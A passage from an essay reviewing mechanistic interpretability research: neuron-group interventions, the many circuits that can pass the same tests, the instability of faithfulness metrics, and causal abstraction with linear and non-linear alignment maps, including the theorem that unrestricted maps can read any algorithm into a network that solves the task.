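Intervening on a group of neurons does not show how much of the group is necessary. Cammarata's essay described removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied similar interventions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

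Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons for each question by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing the selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, carried over to rephrased questions and reappeared on ten new questions, where the lead fell by 24%.

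The answer depended on a nearly constant output from these neurons, which by the usual standards look like a group for capital cities. Yavuz found no evidence that this constant carried anything specific to Paris or any other city. When Yavuz gave the neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead changed by 1% or less. Their values had a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation between questions of 0.12, so they behaved like the component in the table that always outputs 10.

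The second experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz kept only the questions that each model could answer, and copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. In the table, an answer counts as changed when the intermediate answer's score rose above the correct answer's.

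| Model | Questions | Answers changed | Smallest sufficient subset | Disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 questions |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 questions |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 questions |

Patching changed 28 of the 32 answers, and in 26 cases the model's text then began with the intermediate answer. Patching random neurons never changed an answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer.

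Two separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3, and intervening on any one of six neurons lowers that lead by 1.1. Any three of the neurons are then enough to change the answer, so the six contain two separate groups of this kind. If the lead is 6, all six are necessary. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation, since the neurons' effects mostly added up. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

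The neurons had only a small effect on other two-step questions, so they were much more specific to their questions than those in the capital-city experiment. But giving them values from an unrelated two-step question still removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead in a typical case. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

Yavuz's models had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the interventions changed only the last token of the prompt. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their scores and did not check what text the models would write. Yavuz also did not test the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, so the study neither confirms nor refutes that result. It does show that the result does not establish how many of the 18 were necessary or whether other neurons could have had the same effect.

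### Control and use

A successful intervention shows that an analyst can control the output through a unit, for the replacement values and inputs tested. It doesn't show that the network normally uses that unit, which also requires the unit to vary in normal runs as the hypothesis predicts and later layers to respond to that variation. The diagonal in the two-number example allows perfect control of the output, but the network doesn't use it.

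A unit that the network uses may still have a different role from the one the analyst proposes. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and advise researchers to work out where rival accounts predict different effects. Zeroing the capital-city neurons showed that they were causally relevant, but researchers had to patch in values from other questions to find that "neurons for capital cities" was probably the wrong description of their role.

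## How many explanations pass the same tests?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability, where identifiability means that only one explanation of a behaviour meets the stated criteria. To test this, they trained networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate explanation.

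### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. Researchers usually look for a mechanism either by finding a circuit and then interpreting it or by choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

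To search for circuits, they listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, deleted everything else, and kept the subnetworks that still got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, starting from the first layer. A gate has only two values, so the analyst needs a threshold that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. Suppose a circuit has two first-layer neurons, and each outputs the number of 1s in the input:

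| Inputs | Activation | Gate value with threshold 0.5 | Gate value with threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Reading both neurons as OR fails because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) then give the same gate values, but XOR requires different outputs for them. Reading one neuron as OR and the other as AND works, and either neuron can be the OR. The analyst then does the same for the next layer, using the gate values already chosen, and counts every combination that stays consistent up to the output.

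Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 readings for each, or 45,543 readings in total.

To search for an algorithm, they started from a formula such as "OR but not AND". They matched each intermediate result to a group of neurons, decided which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and tested the match by patching. For each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, they copied the intermediate value from one run into the other, in both the formula and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the formula and the network give the same output. They tried only two formulas and found 159 different matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

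Some of these explanations are nearly duplicates. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and these use only six different sets of thresholds. The four readings in each set differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur in normal runs. In the same network, four of the 56 formulas they tried had perfect matches. Two of these, "OR and not AND" and "not (AND or NOR)", where NOR is the opposite of OR, are the same formula with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate values swapped. Removing duplicates would reduce the counts, but several explanations would remain. For example, the OR in the first formula could be in either of two neurons.

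As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. Among the networks with at least one explanation, none had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

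The number of explanations that passed fell as a network of fixed size had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason several explanations pass. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more components, so it's hard to predict from this which effect would be larger.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' computation. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks, so the example is weak evidence of what happens at larger scale.

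### Changing the analyst's settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Yavuz's exhaustive test covered only the subsets of 12 chosen neurons. Researchers can instead keep the model and task fixed and vary the choices an analyst has to make.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-measured the faithfulness of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The researchers who discovered this circuit had reported that it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied details such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to replace activations with averages or with values from other inputs. Depending on the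 combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Like the component that always outputs 10 in the earlier ablation example, this connection must be in the circuit under zero ablation but can be omitted under resampling. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers specify the ablation method. The two circuits don't conflict, because what counts as part of the task differs slightly between the two methods.

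A circuit can have an unstable faithfulness score without being a bad circuit. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the score reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes mainly to the score's formula, which divides the circuit's effect by the model's. If changing the prompt shifts the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.20, the score is 2,000%, although the two shifts differ by only 0.19.

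Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many settings together. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about the same model. The model was again GPT-2 Small and the task was again the one with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven settings:

- the method for scoring connections
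- the ablation method
- the source of the replacement values
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

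Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. This figure would be about 89% if all nine possible statements were equally common. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour is distributed and located in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it is sparse and located in late layers.

Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory, and an official who received both would probably agree. But about two thirds of the circuits behind the most common statement had 10,000 connections, almost a third of all the connections in the model, while many others had only 10. Much of the disagreement is therefore between very large and very small circuits, as Mahale's controls confirm:

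| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% | not reported |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same circuit size, comparing only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The evaluation metric was the most influential single setting, but fixing it still left a disagreement rate of 59.4%. When Mahale held circuit size fixed, discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, so they carry information about the model. Random circuits appear more stable in the top row because the large ones include every component and so always produce the same statement.

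The 27% average also understates how often smaller circuits of the same size disagree. It includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which never disagreed with others of their size. At each smaller size, from 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 34% and 58%. Analysts would most like to use these smaller circuits, because a circuit that includes a third of the model leaves most of the explaining still to do.

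The results are weighted toward one of the four metrics, which supplied 52% of the circuits. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia 160M but had not done so by August 2026.

### Do different circuits do different things?

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the mistake of treating such circuits as rival mechanisms "phantom specialization". They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should produce D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using rare words for some and common words for others.

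The circuits were less specialised than their low overlap suggested. In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 38% (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit), and circuits for different frequencies overlapped slightly less. But the connections that appeared for only one frequency group also helped with the others, providing 81% to 97% as much benefit there. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five groups alone recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

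Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests detected the difference in all six models where ablation had confirmed it. The phantom result also held for a grammar task. This result partly answers Méloux and colleagues' question about scale. Many different circuits can pass the same test in real language models, but the result suggests that they are often versions of one mechanism.

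Mahale disagrees about the circuits in GPT-2. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%, and their mistakes were almost unrelated. Mahale measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 means two circuits succeed on exactly the same examples and 0 means they agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance.

Both numbers are less decisive than they look. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, and such pairs make up about 18% of Mahale's total. Circuits at the low end of the size range averaged only 51% accuracy, so many of them barely perform the task and aren't serious rival explanations.

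Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their average accuracy was between 88% and 96% in the four larger models, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a single mechanism therefore comes from the shared and transferable connections, not from this agreement.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make the strongest case for separate mechanisms. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the task with Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits got every test sentence right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

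Ablations by Chen and colleagues cast doubt on their description of such circuits as alternatives that each support the task independently. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 connections that the two circuits share may therefore matter a great deal. When the researchers found 20 circuits for the task, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy. Measuring overlap by counting every connection equally can hide the importance of the shared ones.

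The shared connections aren't strictly necessary either. Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 to a core of three. Removing these three from the circuits they had found lowered average accuracy to 52%, and when they searched for new circuits without them, they found none with an accuracy above 80% on the whole task. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched separately for each order, they found sparse circuits that worked without the core.

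How researchers define a task can determine whether it seems to have one mechanism or several. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits to match verbs to their subjects in different sentence patterns. The patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. If these circuits really work differently, each explains how the model handles different sentences, so they are not competing explanations. An analyst who averages over all the sentences may describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them.

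### Could simplicity choose?

Preferring the smallest circuit may not settle which explanation to choose. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Smaller circuits also tend to be less accurate, so the analyst has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Chen and colleagues' three-connection circuit got 86.7% of answers right, compared with 100% for circuits of about a thousand connections.

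Preferring the simplest explanation can even lead to the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. A researcher who prefers smaller circuits has no reason to choose one of these over the other, and would reject the correct circuit, which contains both. An intervention can reveal the mistake. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0.

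Researchers can also train models that are simpler to begin with. Wu and colleagues examined transformers in which most weights were zero, hoping that these would use one circuit for all versions of a task. Circuits for different sentence patterns did overlap more as the models became sparser. But circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

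Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour seems to increase the overlap between runs more than requiring it to be small. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports overlaps of 50% to 70% between circuits from 12 random starts on GPT-2 Small. Chen and colleagues used the same method on the task with Mary and John. The lowest overlap between two runs was 34% when a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and 6% when it only had to favour the right name.

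## Could any algorithm be read into any network?

Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches between a tiny network and two formulas, even though they required each variable in a formula to correspond to a group of neurons. Researchers who study larger networks usually allow looser correspondences, because they don't expect a network to store each variable in its own neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the analyst may use any correspondence at all, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

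### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theorem concerns causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm here is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if

τ(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

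where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, recording whether its objects match. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". If we replace the first variable with its value from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the algorithm answers "no". An interchange intervention makes the corresponding change in the network, and IIA measures how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

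To make that change, the analyst applies an alignment map φ to the activation vector, replaces the coordinates assigned to the variable with their values from the second input's run, and maps the result back with φ⁻¹.

In distributed alignment search (DAS), φ is a trained rotation, and the analyst decides how many coordinates each variable gets. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes DAS as a replacement for methods that looked for each variable in a particular set of neurons. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, for example, earlier researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the two variables, but rotating a hidden layer revealed both.

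### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task fits the network with an IIA of 100%, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it
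- the network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task.

They also proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Suppose a network takes two bits and outputs whether they are equal, and an analyst proposes that the network stores the first bit and then compares it with the second. The analyst numbers the four inputs and lets φ map the activation vector for input 1 to (1, 1), the vector for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. Since this coordinate identifies the input, the analyst can use it to look up the first bit.

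Patching from input 3 into input 1 gives the code (3, 1). No normal run produces this code, so the analyst is free to decide which activation vector it stands for. The algorithm determines what the answer should be:

| Patched into | From 1: (0, 0) | From 2: (0, 1) | From 3: (1, 0) | From 4: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0, 0) | equal | equal | different | different |
| 2: (0, 1) | different | different | equal | equal |
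| 3: (1, 0) | equal | equal | different | different |
| 4: (1, 1) | different | different | equal | equal |

For each cell off the diagonal, the analyst picks an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network give the answer in that cell. One is always available, because some vector leads to each answer and infinitely many nearby vectors lead to the same answer. Applying φ⁻¹ to the patched code and running the rest of the network then produces the answer the algorithm requires.

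A rival algorithm might first compute whether the bits are equal, then copy the result to the output. Its table would have one answer per column: equal, different, different, equal. The two algorithms give different answers for patching from input 2 into input 1, but each gets an IIA of 100% on the same network with its own map. Each algorithm's table determines the answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

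Checking for unusual activations may not expose the trick. The chosen vectors never occur in normal runs, but the analyst can place them as close as they like to vectors that do occur and that give the right answer.

### Maps that researchers can train

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: the identity (which leaves the neurons as they are), rotations, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks.

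The first experiment used a network of three 16-neuron layers that performed the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. Rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, whether the algorithm had both equality variables or only the first. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. An analyst who used rotations would report that the equality variables are easiest to find early in the network, but this pattern disappears with the more powerful maps. Non-linear maps even reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

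One algorithm, which stored the first object itself, was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The information was still in the network, since no two of 1.28 million inputs shared an activation vector. But the network mapped inputs with the same equality values very close together. The closest pair with different equality values was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same values among the raw inputs, and about 45 times as far apart in the third layer.

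A non-linear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but when the researchers trained it on 1.28 million examples, its IIA didn't exceed 55% even on those examples. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes. If so, the failure is partly due to the map's size. It is also partly due to the network, from which the first object is hard to read, although equality is easy.

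Their most worrying experiment used networks whose algorithm they knew. Given three pairs, the networks had to answer "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair does, then answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, by rewarding the right response to patches in its second layer. With rotations, the true algorithm had perfect IIA in that layer, while its rival scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. The difference almost disappeared with non-linear maps.

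They also tried four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on all four models even when the models were untrained and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a network that solves the task. But every answer in these experiments passes through the map, which can learn computations that the model hasn't learned.

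### What linear maps assume

A linear map has no free cells to fill in. With any linear φ, the patched vector is

h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P is a fixed matrix that picks out the part of the difference belonging to the variable. The same P has to work for every pair of inputs, so the analyst can't choose a separate result for each one.

This restriction avoids the theorem by assuming that the network stores its variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are a known exception, because they encode a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. However, Feucht and colleagues note that principal component analysis, sparse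 autoencoders and rotation-based DAS all produce linear features, so the standard tools would probably miss a variable stored non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network does, but unrestricted maps can attribute things to it that it doesn't do. In the largest Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. They say this result inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify preferring it.

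Analysts using linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent model of English would follow: use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". A small example shows how a linear map can make this rule appear to work. Let the first coordinate be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let the network produce a plural verb when the second coordinate is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the vectors for "the man" and "the woman" are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

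Now let φ subtract the first coordinate from the second, which gives (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0), and applying φ⁻¹ gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The network never uses gender to choose the verb, but φ has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the output. The subspace illusion works in a similar way, except that the controlling direction there is normally inactive, while here it can be one that the model uses all the time.

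Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second controls the output. They also proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia 1B, the false rule worked much better with a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates than with a rotation alone.

The gender rule was implausible, but their other example was a serious hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it may use a "carry the one" variable. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. Patching the variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and at the best layer such patches usually worked. However, the map relied on two perpendicular directions,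 one that separated sums with a carry from sums without and one that shifted the answer by 10. The same kind of map could also make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no addition algorithm would do.

Removing both directions from the model lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that addition doesn't depend on them, although other components may have compensated. The drop was still slightly larger than usual for random pairs of directions, whose removal left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13.

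### Rocks that run programs

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that simple theories of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A, and a rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different physical states. If we call the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, then by these theories the rock has run the program.

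One reply is that a computer must also behave correctly in situations that didn't arise, which the labels for the rock don't cover. David Chalmers added that a computation's state has several parts, each of which needs its own counterpart in the object, and that these counterparts must have the right causal relations to one another.

The theorem about neural networks satisfies both demands, because its map covers every input and every patch of the relevant kind and gives each variable its own coordinate. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard it as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. It is narrower in another respect, because it applies only to networks that solve the task and keep their inputs distinct, so it does not apply to a rock.

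### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a system

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some translation of the system, where a translation is an invertible change of the system's variables. They are inclined to allow any translation, because an analyst can learn from even a contrived one how to control the system and what each intervention would do. But they deny that every algorithm a system implements is a good explanation of it.

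Their example uses two circuits for the hierarchical equality task, with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces:

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One middle variable | B₁: do the shapes match? | D₁: do the shapes match? |
| Other middle variable | B₂: do the faces match? | D₂: do both pairs match, or neither? |
| Output | 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, otherwise 0 | copy of D₂ |

In the second circuit, D₂ is already the final answer, and D₁ has no effect on the output. But we can translate the second circuit into the first by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise.

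Suppose neither pair matches. In the first circuit, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the output is 1. In the second, D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, which translates correctly into B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0. Setting B₁ to 1 changes the first circuit's output to 0, but setting D₁ to 1 doesn't change the second circuit's output. To reproduce the effect, the translation must also change D₂ to 0. The second circuit never compares B₁ with B₂, so the comparison has to happen in the translation.

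The definition of abstraction can't rule out reading any algorithm into any network, because it treats redefined variables as no worse than the original ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that analysts can turn any abstraction of a system into an abstraction of an invertible translation of that system.

Many people would still say that the second circuit doesn't use the first algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this intuition to what we want from explanations. We usually want to know how a system will handle new inputs, what will happen after further learning, and how it will cope with a task whose boundaries are vague. We rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers it gives at one moment.

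Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we think the child uses the first algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction depends on the arrows feeding into the same internal comparison. If the comparison exists only in the analyst's translation, we have no reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

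### Does generalisation pick out one map?

Some evidence supports this reply. In the first Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on different names, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still had a perfect IIA on the trained one. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as the same price question in a different currency.

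But this test rules out only some maps. On the trained Pythia model, rotations also reached a reasonably high IIA with new names, so the test doesn't distinguish between the linear and non-linear maps. The maps that fitted the wrong algorithm to the three-pair networks worked on held-out inputs, as did the map for the doubtful carry variable. Those inputs were of the same kind as the training data, so a harder test might still rule out these maps.

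Finite testing alone can't settle the question. A contributor to the online discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that if an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model on n inputs, one can construct a second model that agrees with the first on all n but doesn't fit the algorithm on input n + 1. An analyst who has tested only those n inputs can't tell which model they have. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes a stricter definition that requires an abstraction to hold in every possible environment, but there are infinitely many environments to check.

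Predicting what happens on input n + 1 therefore requires a further assumption, and Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on simplicity. They argue that researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour compression. If they are right, the network is more likely to have learned a simple algorithm. Experiments can test this claim about learning.

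However, the analyst still has to decide what should be simple. If we count comparisons between two values, the first circuit needs three and the second needs four, one for D₁ and three for D₂. Always choosing the simpler algorithm would therefore attribute the first algorithm to the second circuit, which is what seemed wrong. If we also count the comparison in the translation, the first algorithm needs four too, and the two tie. The translation can't break the tie, because the same rule (D₂ is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal) works in both directions.

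Simplicity also matters when a system makes mistakes. Suppose a network follows the first algorithm except for one pair of faces, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network better. We can say that the network misrepresents those faces only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it describes the network less accurately. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this, and suggest that simpler algorithms may be better for prediction.

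Other work from 2026 restricts the maps without fully resolving the problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its consistency score alone can't exclude contrived maps. The paper reduces the risk by giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level ones, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It leaves parsimony to future research. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer.

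*Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests that the difficulty of a task could narrow the choice. If two networks solve a hard enough task and match at two adjacent layers up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), their individual coordinates also match, apart from scaling. This would be a reason, independent of the analyst's taste, to prefer particular coordinates. But the result compares two networks, not a network and an algorithm, and it concerns minimal solutions, so it still requires simplicity, in this case of the networks.

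### The same dispute about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, while a powerful one may learn to compute the property on its own. If every input has its own activation vector, a powerful enough probe can recover any property of the input, whether or not the network uses it.

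The theorem shows that interventions don't solve the problem with probes if the analyst also trains the map used to intervene. Interventions test what a network uses and not only what it stores, but a powerful alignment map can supply the causal effect itself, just as a powerful probe can supply knowledge that the network lacks.

To address the problems with probes, some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported its accuracy together with its complexity. Others measured how short a description of the labels the probe made possible, which penalised complicated probes. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these methods settled the dispute.

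Reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity at least avoids an arbitrary cut-off. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task with Mary and John around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every step, even before training, so its accuracy revealed nothing about what the model had learned. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. These results suggest that the variable became easier to reach as the model learned the task. But "easier" depends on which maps the analyst chooses, and a different family could rank the same variables in a different order.

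## Which checks separate the model's structure from the method's?

One check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If it finds an equally good explanation there, the explanation probably comes from the data or the method itself. For example, an alignment map's perfect score on a trained model is weak evidence about that model's structure if the same map also scores perfectly on an untrained one.

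### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model passages with some words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those words had activated the entry.

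On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the random networks do contain structure that a dictionary can recover, and that structure depends on each word having a consistent vector.

One possible explanation is that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few word directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

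Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

If the input to a random linear layer is a sparse combination of directions, the layer maps each direction to a new one but leaves the coefficients unchanged, so most of them are still zero. A sparse dictionary can therefore fit the layer's output about as well as its input.

Entries in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while entries in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. One entry in a random network, for example, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A measure of the range of tokens that entries responded to distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the description scores had not.

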